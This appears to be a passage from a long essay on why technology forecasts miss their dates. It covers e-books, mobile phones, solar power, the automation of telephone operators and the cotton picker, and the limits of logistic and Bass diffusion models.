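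Battery limitations explain the delay in electric cars better than carmakers' opposition to the quotas, which some campaigners blame. General Motors' 1996 EV1 used lead-acid batteries and had a range of less than about 100 miles. Lithium-ion batteries made longer ranges affordable, and their price fell by nearly 90% between 2010 and the early 2020s. Norway was the first country where battery cars reached a tenth of new sales, in 2014, with lithium-ion batteries and very generous tax breaks.

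### E-books

In 2013 the accountancy firm PwC projected that Americans would spend more on consumer e-books than on printed consumer books by 2017. The trend looked convincing, since Amazon had launched its Kindle reader in 2007 and within about five years e-books had gone from almost nothing to around a fifth of American trade publishers' revenue. Growth then stalled, and by 2024 their share had fallen to roughly a tenth. These figures leave out many self-published e-books, but adding them wouldn't come close to putting e-books ahead of print.

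PwC's forecast that e-books would overtake print was still unfulfilled at the end of 2025, so its error is at least plus eight years. That figure assumes they eventually will, but there is no sign of this in the past decade's sales. If they never do, the forecast was wrong about direction and has no timing error.

PwC seems to have extended the steep part of an S-shaped curve whose ceiling was much lower than it looked. It is less clear why the ceiling was low. Large publishers regained control over e-book prices in 2014 and 2015 and raised many of them, but growth had already stalled. A missing complement seems an unlikely cause, since most readers already owned a phone or tablet that could display a book. The remaining possibility is that many people prefer paper, which would mean print books were better than the forecasters thought.

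### Mobile phones

The most famous forecast about mobile phones is that the United States would have 900,000 subscribers by 2000, but accounts differ on who made it and what it covered. According to the company history *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, the cable television owner Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in an AT&T filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. Sisodia, a business professor writing in about 1994, credited AT&T's Bell Labs. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits the consultancy McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1980, and adds that McKinsey didn't think the technology was worth pursuing. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* gives 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world.

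These versions could be partly compatible, since McKinsey might have supplied a number that AT&T then filed. But the filing is the best lead, because that account includes a document, a year and a person who acted on it. According to the company history, AT&T also built the country's first cellular systems, which fits badly with the story that it gave up as soon as it saw the forecast.

American cellular service opened in October 1983 and passed a million subscribers less than four years later, according to RCR Wireless. It therefore reached the 900,000 forecast for 2000 by 1987 at the latest, an error of about minus 13 years. WatersTechnology puts the actual number of subscribers in 2000 at 109 million, about 120 times the forecast. When use grows this fast, a timing error of a decade or so becomes a very large error in quantity.

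Even the low figure was enough for McCaw to start buying licences, at about $4.50 for each person living in the area covered. He used AT&T's data to convince bankers that the licences were worth more than that, and borrowed heavily against the licences. In 1989 his company bought a rival's licences at a price equivalent to $350 a person. AT&T then bought McCaw's company in a deal worth $11.5 billion.

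Forecasters continued to underestimate the cellular market after the phones went on sale. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, collected forecasts that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992. One forecaster expected the market to grow by 15 per cent a year, which would double it in five years. It grew by almost 49 per cent a year worldwide from 1991 to 1995, doubling in less than two years. Three other forecasts put European subscribers in 2000 at between 11.5 and 20 million, but there were already more than 19 million by mid-1995.

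Kelly, of the ITU, explains in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* why growth picked up again from 1993 after it had begun to slow. The reasons varied by country. Germany moved from analogue to digital networks, Hong Kong relieved a shortage of network capacity and radio spectrum, the Philippines licensed new competitors that cut prices, and Swedish shops began selling handsets like any other consumer product. Forecasters had underestimated demand because they judged it from a service that was still small and expensive.

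That explains the forecasts of the early 1990s better than the one from about 1981, when America had no commercial cellular service to extrapolate from. The most likely cause of the earlier error is similar, though. *So What?* recounts that McKinsey's assessment focused on bulky handsets and poor batteries, faults of the first models that later ones mostly did not have.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2010 edition predicted that the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. It reached that capacity around the beginning of 2015, about nine years earlier than predicted, and had well over 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

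For years, the IEA underestimated how quickly solar power would grow. In each new outlook, it raised its starting level to include the panels installed since the last one, but still forecast that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. The price of panels fell by around 90% during the 2010s. Subsidies created a market, and Chinese factories grew to supply it. Larger factories made panels more cheaply, so panels also sold in places without subsidies.

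The IEA replies that the scenarios in its outlooks show what would follow from stated policies, and that it doesn't claim to predict which policies governments will adopt. This is a fair defence of the earliest outlooks, since governments went on to do more than they had promised. It is a weaker defence of the later ones, because prices had by then been falling for years, and assuming that this would hardly affect sales was a judgement about the market rather than about policy.

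### The errors side by side

| Product | Event scored | Forecast made | Predicted year | Actual year | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | A million users in the US | about 1970 | 1980 | 2006 to 2010 | +26 to +30 |
| Paper cheques | Electronic payments replace them in the US | 1966 | 1980 | 2003 (overtaken); still in use in 2024 | +23; at least +44 |
| Electric cars | 10% of new-car sales in California | 1990 | 2003 | 2022 | +19 |
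| E-books | Revenue passes that of print in the US | 2013 | 2017 | not by 2025 | at least +8 |
| Mobile phones | 900,000 subscribers in the US | by 1981 | 2000 | by 1987 | about −13 |
| Solar power | 180 gigawatts worldwide | 2010 | 2024 | early 2015 | −9 |

All six forecasts fail the 30 per cent rule that Fye and Mullins used. The errors are mostly larger for the products that arrived late, partly because a product can't arrive earlier than the day the forecast is made, but there is no limit on how late it can be. The IEA was forecasting 14 years ahead, for example, so solar power could not have beaten its date by more than 14 years.

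### What forecasters stood to gain

Many of the people who promised a checkless society had something to sell. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson, told the bankers' automation conference in 1965 that electronic transactions might virtually eliminate the need for cash "in our lifetime", soon after IBM had launched a new line of computers. John Diebold, whose firm built computer systems for banks, wrote that the cashless society was "no longer an option but a necessity". Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues explain why such forecasts bring rewards long before anyone can check them. Once an industry believes a change is inevitable, a bank that stays out immediately looks backward, whatever happens ten years later. Ambitious young bankers therefore had good reason to join in.

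Regulators can also gain from early dates. California set its quotas to make carmakers work on batteries, and a quota for 2022 would have put little pressure on anyone in 1990.

But self-interest doesn't reliably make forecasts too early. In the ITU's collection, Motorola, which made mobile phones, forecast 100 million users worldwide by 2000. The actual total was just under 80 million at the end of 1995 and growing by almost half each year, so Motorola's date was probably about four years too late. Kelly found that equipment suppliers, network operators and consultancies had all underestimated the market, and thought their caution understandable. A supplier that builds too many handsets has to pay for them. AT&T was far too optimistic about the Picturephone and, if the filing story is right, far too pessimistic about mobile phones, so nobody could have worked out which way to correct its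 forecasts just from knowing that it had money at stake.

Forecasters with nothing to sell also made mistakes. The IEA doesn't sell power stations, but it got solar power badly wrong. Mitchell was also wrong, and he worked for a central bank, the Federal Reserve, although it did have an interest in cutting the cost of handling cheques.

A proper test would compare forecasts of the same event, made at the same time, by people who would profit from an early date and people who would not. Two cheque forecasts from the American Bankers Association come close. While its director of automation was predicting a checkless system by 1980, the chairman of its automation committee was writing an unpublished memorandum, cited by Clarke, about how many cheques banks would have to process. In that memorandum, from early 1969, he forecast 34.5 billion for 1975. That was too high, since the total was still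 only 32.8 billion in 1979, but it was a far better guide than the checkless prediction. The two men had the same employer, so its interests can't explain the difference. The purposes of the forecasts might, since one was part of a public campaign to persuade banks to change and the other was for colleagues dealing with the paper. A single pair can't establish a rule, but whenever a company publicly announces a date, its internal planning figure is worth looking for.

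### Choosing cases in hindsight

These six forecasts were chosen because their timing was wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts go wrong or in which direction. Four of the products arrived later than predicted and two arrived earlier, but that split depends on which products were chosen. If the paperless office and driverless cars had replaced mobile phones and solar power on the list, none would have arrived early.

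Choosing products that did arrive, or still might, also makes direction look easier to predict than it is. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues describe a timeline of the future in *Tomorrow's World*, a 1970 book based on a British television series. Its predictions included a Soviet landing on Mars in 1988 and a polar city of half a million people by the same year. Neither could appear in the table above, because neither has an actual arrival date. The timeline also included computer terminals in homes by 1980 and a "world computer-information bank" by 1994, which was not far off. Forecasts like those are missing from the table because few people retell predictions that came true roughly on time.

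Retelling can also change a forecast. People enjoy repeating the mobile phone figure as McKinsey's estimate for the whole world because that is more embarrassing than a line in a regulatory filing about the United States.

Hindsight also affects explanations, because once a product is known to be late, it is easy to find an obstacle and call it the cause. An explanation deserves more trust if someone identified the obstacle while the outcome was still open. The explanation for cheques does well on this test, because Clarke described the attraction of float in 1970 and Mitchell described the uncoordinated banks and hidden costs in 1975, decades before electronic payments took over. The explanation for electric cars also does well, since the board's own experts reported the battery problem in the mid-1990s. The explanation for e-books does worst, because people cited a preference for paper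 after sales had stalled, and could just as easily have cited a preference for screens if sales had kept rising.

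## Telephone operators and cotton pickers: jobs mechanised decades after the warnings

AT&T's engineers recorded the obstacles to automatic telephone exchanges while they were still facing them, and the company kept their memoranda. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) combines these archives with newspapers and census records to examine why AT&T took so long to replace the operators who connected its calls.

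In the early days of the telephone, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange to the right line. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. In its network, the Bell System, 32 per cent of telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

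In 1940 Rose Sullivan told a congressional hearing that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in a few years. AT&T closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978. If "a few years" means five, her forecast was 33 years too early. Extending the growth of the 1930s in a straight line would have given a completion date of about 1954, which was also far too early.

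Ten years before the hearing, an internal AT&T memorandum of 1930 made the opposite prediction, that if growth continued the company would need most of the young women in American cities as operators, also "in a few years". Neither happened that soon. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), gives census counts of 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Employment grew by a third in the 1920s, even as dial spread to a third of Bell telephones, because people were making so many more calls. Postal employment grew for a similar reason while e-mail was spreading.

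### One task with many connections

Adoption was slow for the first thirty years partly because the machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it offered neither significant savings nor better service. The company ran trials almost continuously from 1907, and the machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 its engineers recommended dial equipment for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

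Even a good machine couldn't simply replace the operator, because much of the telephone business depended on her. In a city with several exchanges, for example, a telephone number consisted of an exchange name and four digits, which the caller read out to her. A dial could send only digits, so AT&T printed letters beside them to let callers dial the first three letters of the exchange name. This meant issuing new directories as well as new telephones.

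Billing had to change too, because operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for charges. They also helped callers who didn't know the number, dealt with emergencies and sorted out bad connections, so AT&T needed new ways to do all of this. It had to rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. Customers had to learn to dial, so the company taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some were annoyed at having to do the work themselves. Dial also upset the accounts on which regulators based telephone charges, because it replaced wages, which rose and fell with the number of calls, with the fixed cost of equipment.

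Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, but the cutover, when workers moved the lines from the switchboard to the machine, took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that switching was hard to mechanise because it was connected to the rest of AT&T's business, whoever did the work. They reject the explanation that the operator's job combined switching with tasks machines couldn't do, because AT&T was able to give call timing and similar tasks to other workers when it installed dial.

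### A model of an integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task "integral" if it interacts with all the others, and they use a simple model to show why such a task is hard to automate. A firm carries out *n* activities, such as billing and giving out numbers. Each activity requires a task of its own plus the integral task, which here is switching. People or machines can do either task. The cost of an activity is

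1 − (α/2) × (how many of its two tasks are automated) − β (if the two tasks match)

The tasks match if people do both or machines do both. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and the saving from having them match is β. Automating each task requires an investment of θ.

Suppose there are four activities, α is 0.20, β is 0.15 and θ is 1,000. (The full model also makes costs rise with complexity and lets the firm choose its price. This example leaves both out.)

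| What the firm automates | Cost of one activity | Running cost per unit of service | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Switching only | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 3.60 | 1,000 |
| Switching and the four other tasks | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 2.60 | 5,000 |

Automating switching alone makes the service more expensive to run, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator at switching. The firm gains 0.10 from the machine but loses 0.15 on each activity because the tasks no longer fit together, so it wouldn't make this change even if the machine were free. The same is true whenever β is greater than α/2.

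Automating everything saves 0.80 per unit but costs 5,000, so it pays only if the firm sells more than 6,250 units. A city exchange that sells 10,000 units saves 8,000 and should automate, while a town exchange that sells 1,000 saves only 800 and should wait. If better engineering later cuts the cost to 100 per task, or 500 in all, the town exchange should automate too.

Feigenbaum and Gross didn't measure β for AT&T, so their model shows how connections between tasks could have slowed the company's mechanisation, but not how much of the delay they caused.

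### Why small towns waited

Size also mattered because *N* subscribers have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections between them. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. As a network grew, operators had to learn more switchboard positions and pass more calls through other operators. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service rises with the square of the number of subscribers. On that assumption, a city with ten times as many subscribers as a town saves a hundred times as much by automating.

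Larger cities tended to get dial service first, which fits this explanation well. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest. The employment rate of young women made no detectable difference, so a general shortage of workers doesn't explain which cities went first. The Depression and the Second World War slowed installation, but not long enough to explain a delay of decades.

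The square rule is probably too strong, though. Figures in the same study imply that the American telephone industry had about 33 employees per thousand telephones in 1902 and 22 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial exchanges. These totals include linemen and clerks and mix large exchanges with small ones, but the decline is hard to reconcile with costs rising steeply everywhere. Small exchanges could also have their own reasons to automate. Some of Strowger's first customers were small rural companies, independent of AT&T, that found it difficult to staff a switchboard around the clock.

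The city data also stop in 1940, when 40 per cent of Bell telephones were still manual. Catalina, which had only about 2,000 people in 1978, shows clearly enough that small places were the last to change. But the explanation for the changes between 1940 and 1978 is extrapolated from the previous 21 years.

### Which other jobs changed

If switching was connected to everything else, dial should have changed other jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross tested this in cities that had up to 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed to dial in a single cutover. They compared the change in telephone employment after the cutover in 261 such cities with the change over the same years in about 2,600 that had no cutover by 1940. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that were happening everywhere.

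The number of female operators fell by 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 per cent, although Feigenbaum and Gross round it to "nearly 50". The remaining operators were on average a year and a half older, probably because long-distance and emergency calls needed more experience. The industry employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers after a cutover, and fewer electricians. Total telephone employment fell by about 23 per cent. For the rarer occupations, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because a typical city in the sample had hardly any mechanics or electrical engineers.

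This is good evidence that AT&T had to reorganise other work to adopt dial switching, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay. A firm might make the same changes quickly once it had a machine worth buying.

### Was AT&T a special case?

AT&T might have had little reason to save on wages, because it had a near-monopoly in most of its markets and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this sort of regulation instead favoured machines, since a company allowed a certain percentage on its capital can justify higher charges by owning more equipment. Local newspapers reported that telephone companies did raise their rates to pay for dial. Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, were also slow. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia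 in 1991.

These comparisons test whether American regulation caused the delay, but not whether a lack of competition did, since the British and Australian services had no real rivals either. The independent American companies are a better test of the effect of competition. Thousands of them entered the market after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and they could buy Strowger's equipment long before AT&T used it, but only a handful did. Many served rural areas, where the savings were smallest, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that monopoly wasn't the main reason for the first thirty years of delay.

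AT&T's archive rules out ignorance, lack of money and disputes with suppliers as reasons for its delay, because the company knew about the technology, had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. The archive also shows what managers believed at the time, although an internal history from 1937 may present slowness as prudence.

AT&T's records can't show how typical the company was. Economists study it partly because its automation took so long. Feigenbaum and Gross mention that other technologies, such as hybrid seed corn, spread fast because they required few other changes, and they expect uses of AI to differ in the same way. The records also can't show how much of the ninety years each cause accounts for, because there is no similar company with the same machine but simpler billing to compare.

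### Operators in post and the women who came after them

The national change took decades, but an individual operator could lose her job overnight. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill city ten miles away, switched in March 1939. An accurate national forecast would have been of little use to an operator in either city.

To find out what happened to these women, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one ten-yearly census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators, roughly one in six. They weighted the results to make this group more representative. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that had a cutover and in cities that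 did not.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators than those in cities that had not, a reduction of about a third in the share who would otherwise have stayed in the job. The effect was 12 to 14 points for women who were over 25 at the start. These older women were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain.

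Among the women who still had jobs, those who had been through a cutover were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations typically paid around 5 per cent less than those of operators in cities without dial. The census didn't ask about income until 1940, so these figures use each occupation's typical pay and miss any pay cuts within an occupation.

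A 1933 government survey covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Mechanisation would probably have had larger effects on operators over ten years if they had usually stayed in the job longer. Turnover was up to 40 per cent a year, according to AT&T memoranda, and many young women at the time left paid work when they married. Women who had made a career of operating switchboards lost the most.

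Young women who reached working age after a cutover did better. The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. (The study concentrates on this group because AT&T hired mainly from it and employed no Black operators until after 1940.) Yet the share of the group in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, and there was no sign that more of them were staying in school or marrying instead.

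That result is less precise than it sounds. The share of the whole group working as operators fell by 0.66 points, so employment would have fallen by the same amount if none of the women had found other work. The standard error of the employment estimate is 0.43 points, so a fall of 0.66 is unlikely, but the usual 5 per cent test does not rule it out.

Feigenbaum and Gross also looked at which jobs the women took. Among those in work, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 and the share who were waitresses by 0.8. Some increase elsewhere was inevitable because the shares have to add up to 100%. But most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers were finding new uses for these workers. The losses were harder to absorb in manufacturing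 cities and during the Depression.

### The mechanical cotton picker

The warnings about cotton were louder than those about telephones and came when the machine was much newer. In the 1930s workers across the American South still picked cotton by hand. The brothers John and Mack Rust of Memphis built a machine that pulled cotton from the plant with smooth, wet spindles, and feared that it would do social damage. In May 1936 Science News published *Death Knell of Cotton Pickers Suggested at Conference* (1936). In TIME's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936), Charles Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, predicted that machines would harvest "a large proportion" of the South's cotton within five years.

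On 31 August 1936 the Rust brothers demonstrated their picker at Stoneville, Mississippi, to hundreds of planters, bankers and officials. TIME's *Picker Problems* quoted an observer who thought that if the machine succeeded, it would put an end to tenants and family-sized farms. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust*, the machine picked cotton but knocked some to the ground and mixed leaves and stems into the rest, which lowered the cotton's price. The Rusts' company still promised 500 machines for the 1937 season.

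The Rust picker was not a commercial success in the 1930s, which Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, attribute to missing technical features and the Depression. In 1943 the War Production Board refused to let the farm machinery maker International Harvester build a picker factory. The company began commercial production in 1948, using barbed spindles. Berry had favoured barbs in his letter because smooth needles dropped too much cotton, so he was right about the design as well as the direction of change.

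Machines picked almost none of the cotton crop in 1946. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) puts their share at 10 per cent in 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later. An International Harvester manager quoted in *Invention & Technology* gave 96 per cent for 1969. The regional figures below combine Heinicke and Grove's dates with cost estimates from their earlier study, which are in cents per pound at 1960 prices.

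| Region | Machine cost, 1949 | Hand cost, 1949 | Machines passed 10% of crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 1960 | 9 |

Even if a tenth counts as "a large proportion", Berry's date of 1941 was 12 years too early for the Delta states and 19 years too early for the Southeast.

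The Southeast mechanised last because machines there didn't become consistently cheaper than hand picking until 1961. In the Delta, machines were already cheaper in 1949, but mechanisation still took a long time because of weeding. Until the late 1950s, growers in the humid South got the best results by thinning and weeding the crop by hand. A planter who bought a picker still needed a large workforce earlier in the season, and those people could also pick. Herbicides removed the need for them. As with telephone switching, automating one task was worth much less while people still did the tasks around it.

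Some historians have instead blamed the delay on Southern customs, such as the obligation some landowners felt to keep their workers employed. Heinicke and Grove doubt that this mattered much once the machine was on sale. The Delta and the Southeast had similar customs and levels of schooling, but the Delta began mechanising seven years earlier, and the Southeast mechanised fastest of all once it began.

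### Did the machine push workers out?

The forecasters of 1936 assumed that the machine would push pickers off the land. Better-paid factory jobs may instead have drawn pickers away, so that growers bought machines because they couldn't find enough workers. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to factory wages and 21 per cent to the machine. Donald Holley, a historian of the cotton picker, later used a similar method and attributed 60 per cent to wages and 40 per cent to the machine. If these estimates are right, the forecasters were wrong about the main cause as well as the date.

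The real rate for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, as one would expect if growers wanted fewer pickers. Grove and Heinicke cite this fall against the view that workers were mainly leaving for better jobs, since growers would then have had to pay more to keep the rest.

They then estimated what caused the decline in hand picking in twelve states, including two factors that earlier studies had left out, falling cotton prices and government programmes that paid or required farmers to plant less. In their preferred estimate, cheaper machine harvesting accounts for 47 per cent of the average yearly decline and higher wages outside farming for only 4 per cent. The programme that paid farmers to take land out of cotton also had a large effect while it ran.

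The exact percentages depend heavily on whether the equation for growers' demand includes crop yields. Without yields, the machine's share drops to 10 per cent and that of outside wages rises to 26 per cent. Including yields is sensible, since a bigger crop needs more pickers, but the estimates vary too much to establish how much each factor contributed. The fall in pay is stronger evidence that demand for pickers shrank faster than supply, though it can't show how much of that was due to the machine.

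Whether machines drove workers out also depends on the decade. Hardly any machines were in the fields during the Second World War, so they can't have driven out the workers who left then, and the war turned a surplus of cotton workers into a shortage. In 1950, between 75 and 100 South Carolina growers bought mechanical pickers in case they ran short of labour, but still had the crop picked by hand. The economic historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, which fits both the wartime shortage and the later fall in pay.

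## Measured rates at which technologies spread

Machines took between 9 and 14 years to go from picking a tenth of a region's cotton to picking nine-tenths. If technologies generally spread at steady rates like these, a forecaster could measure a new technology's first few per cent of use and calculate when it would overtake the old one. Researchers have tried this for more than fifty years, but the curves they use fit existing data much better than they forecast later adoption.

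### The logistic model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed the version that most forecasters of substitution still start from. If s(t) is the new technology's share of use in year t, then

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the year when the new technology's share s reaches one half, and k is the speed of substitution. If only two technologies compete, t₀ is the dominance date. The formula follows from assuming that the share grows at a rate proportional to both the new technology's current share and the share it has yet to gain, or ds/dt = k·s(1 − s).

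Forecasters usually rearrange the formula as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the newcomer's share divided by the incumbent's. In this form the S-curve becomes a straight line with slope k that crosses zero in the year t₀. Two early measurements are enough to draw the line and extend it to a predicted date when the newcomer becomes dominant.

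Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has won a few per cent of the market, the substitution runs to completion at the same speed. Their method works only if that is true. E-books won more than a few per cent of the book market but have not replaced print.

Marketing researchers more often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes its two forces, innovation (p) and imitation (q). If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, those who haven't adopt at a rate of p + qF. Some people buy regardless of what others do, and the rest become more likely to buy as more people around them have bought. When p is zero, the model gives the logistic curve again, and q is its speed. But users of the Bass model usually also have to estimate how many people will ever adopt, which Fisher and Pry avoided by assuming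 that everyone would.

### What makes some technologies spread faster

In a 1957 study of how American farmers replaced traditional corn with hybrid seed, the economist Zvi Griliches found that adoption followed an S-curve in every state, but with different starting dates, speeds (k) and ceilings. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from a tenth to nine-tenths in about four years. Farmers in Alabama started roughly a decade later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed much of the difference in k to how much a farmer gained by switching, and much of the difference in starting dates to how much seed companies could earn by developing a hybrid for the area.

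In 1961 Edwin Mansfield extended the idea to equipment that firms had to buy. He followed twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) summarises his finding that firms copied an innovator sooner when the innovation was more profitable, and later when it required a larger investment.

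A forecaster could in principle estimate k from expected profits before there is any adoption to measure, but would have to predict the future price and performance of both the new technology and the incumbent. Griliches and Mansfield didn't have to do this, because they knew how profitable the technologies they studied had turned out to be.

The S-shape also doesn't show why people are adopting, since both of the main explanations that Fink and colleagues describe can produce it. In "epidemic" models, people adopt after learning from earlier adopters, so adoption keeps itself going. In "rank" models, firms differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts when the technology becomes good or cheap enough for its own purposes. If the price stops falling, adoption continues in an epidemic model but stops in a rank model. It is therefore much safer to assume that a substitution will run to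 completion when adoption follows an epidemic model.

### From one per cent to one half

A small error in k causes a large error in the date. A technology with a 1 per cent share has odds of 1 to 99, so it needs ln(99)/k, or about 4.6/k, years to reach half the market. That is about 15 years if k is 0.3 and 23 years if k is 0.2. The table below shows both cases, along with a technology that starts at the faster speed but never exceeds 40 per cent of the market.

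| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.3, ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| After 2 years | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After 5 years | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| After 15 years | 17% | 48% | 28% |
| Year it reaches half | 23 | 15 | never |

After two years, the two speeds give shares of 1.5 and 1.8 per cent, which are difficult to tell apart with most surveys, even though the dominance dates are eight years apart. But in every column the share more than doubles within five years, which is enough to show that the new technology is gaining on the old one. Early data are therefore a better guide to the direction of substitution than to its timing.

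Early growth only partly settles even the direction of substitution. It shows that a newcomer is gaining users, but whether it will win most of them depends on its maximum market share, which has hardly begun to affect its growth. After five years, the technology that will take over and the one that will stop at 40 per cent differ in market share by a fifth of a percentage point.

### How early fits go wrong

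Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, fitted a logistic curve to the case count of a simulated epidemic at successive dates, as a forecaster would have done at the time. Until the real midpoint arrived, each new fit put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, so the estimate kept moving later. The estimates of the final number of cases were also unstable. Fitting a different S-curve wouldn't solve this, because curves that match exactly in the early years can have very different ceilings.

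The same thing happens with real products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined published fits of the Bass model and similar models. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the end of the data, and the estimated strength of imitation tended to fall as later years were added. A ceiling that is too low and a speed that is too high both make the midpoint look closer than it is. A forecaster who estimates the ceiling from the data therefore tends to expect the technology to level off too soon, while one who assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent risks repeating PwC's mistake with e-books.

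Better statistical methods can help only to a limited extent. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved that if adoption spreads mainly by imitation, no unbiased method can reliably estimate the eventual number of adopters until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. Roughly, if N people will eventually adopt, the forecaster has to see about N^(2/3) of them adopt first. For a market of a million, that is about 10,000 people, or 1 per cent. If adoption starts with one person and grows at a constant percentage rate, it takes two-thirds as long to reach 10,000 as to reach a million, because the logarithm of 10,000 is two-thirds of the logarithm of a million. If the peak comes after 30 years, the forecaster has to wait about 20.

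Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in data on products sold by Amazon. Their limit is also optimistic, since it assumes that the Bass model is exactly right. It is less severe when many people adopt without copying anyone, and a forecaster can avoid it by using outside knowledge of the market's size. They also showed that the rate of imitation is much easier to estimate than the size of the market. This helps in predicting dates, because at k = 0.3 doubling the eventual market delays its midpoint by only 2.3 years. But the proof assumes that the rate stays constant, and early adopters often differ from later ones. If the majority is slower to copy, even a perfect measurement of the early rate gives a date that is too early.

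Fitting a curve too early can produce large forecasting errors, as *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) shows for home solar panels. A Bass model fitted to the early stage of adoption missed later numbers of adopters by 47 per cent on average. A model of how households weigh the costs and benefits of buying now or later missed by 16 per cent, but it requires far more data.

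Forecasters can instead study the decline of the older technology. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) tested several methods on 25 technologies that were being replaced. The logistic and Bass models performed best of four standard curves, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three data points did as well or better. Managers with forecasting experience also beat the curves when they saw the figures in a table, but not when they saw them in a graph.

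### Marchetti's energy forecasts

In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), the physicist Cesare Marchetti applied the logistic model to energy, treating wood, coal, oil and gas as products competing for a market, "like different brands of soap". He plotted the log-odds of each fuel's share and found that the lines stayed nearly straight for decades, through wars, depressions and price swings. Worldwide, a new energy source took about a hundred years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market, a k of about 0.05.

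Marchetti then tested the method on past data. Using American data from the 1930s, he predicted oil's share of the country's energy up to 1970 and reported errors of less than 1 per cent. He and Nebojsa Nakicenovic later fitted world data from 1900 to 1920 and projected them fifty years ahead. The projection for natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points at the end, and those for the other fuels were closer. They wrote that it was as though the energy system followed a schedule.

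Their forecasts of the real future can now be compared with what happened.

| Projection from the 1970s | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The world phases out coal relatively quickly | Coal supplied about a quarter of commercial energy in 2000 and slightly more in 2024 |
| Natural gas becomes the dominant fuel within 50 years | Gas supplied about a quarter in 2024, less than oil or coal |
| Nuclear power supplies 6 per cent of world energy in 2000 | It supplied 6 to 7 per cent, and has since slipped to about 5 |
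| Solar power stays negligible for 50 years | It produced about 7 per cent of electricity in 2024, but a much smaller share of all energy |
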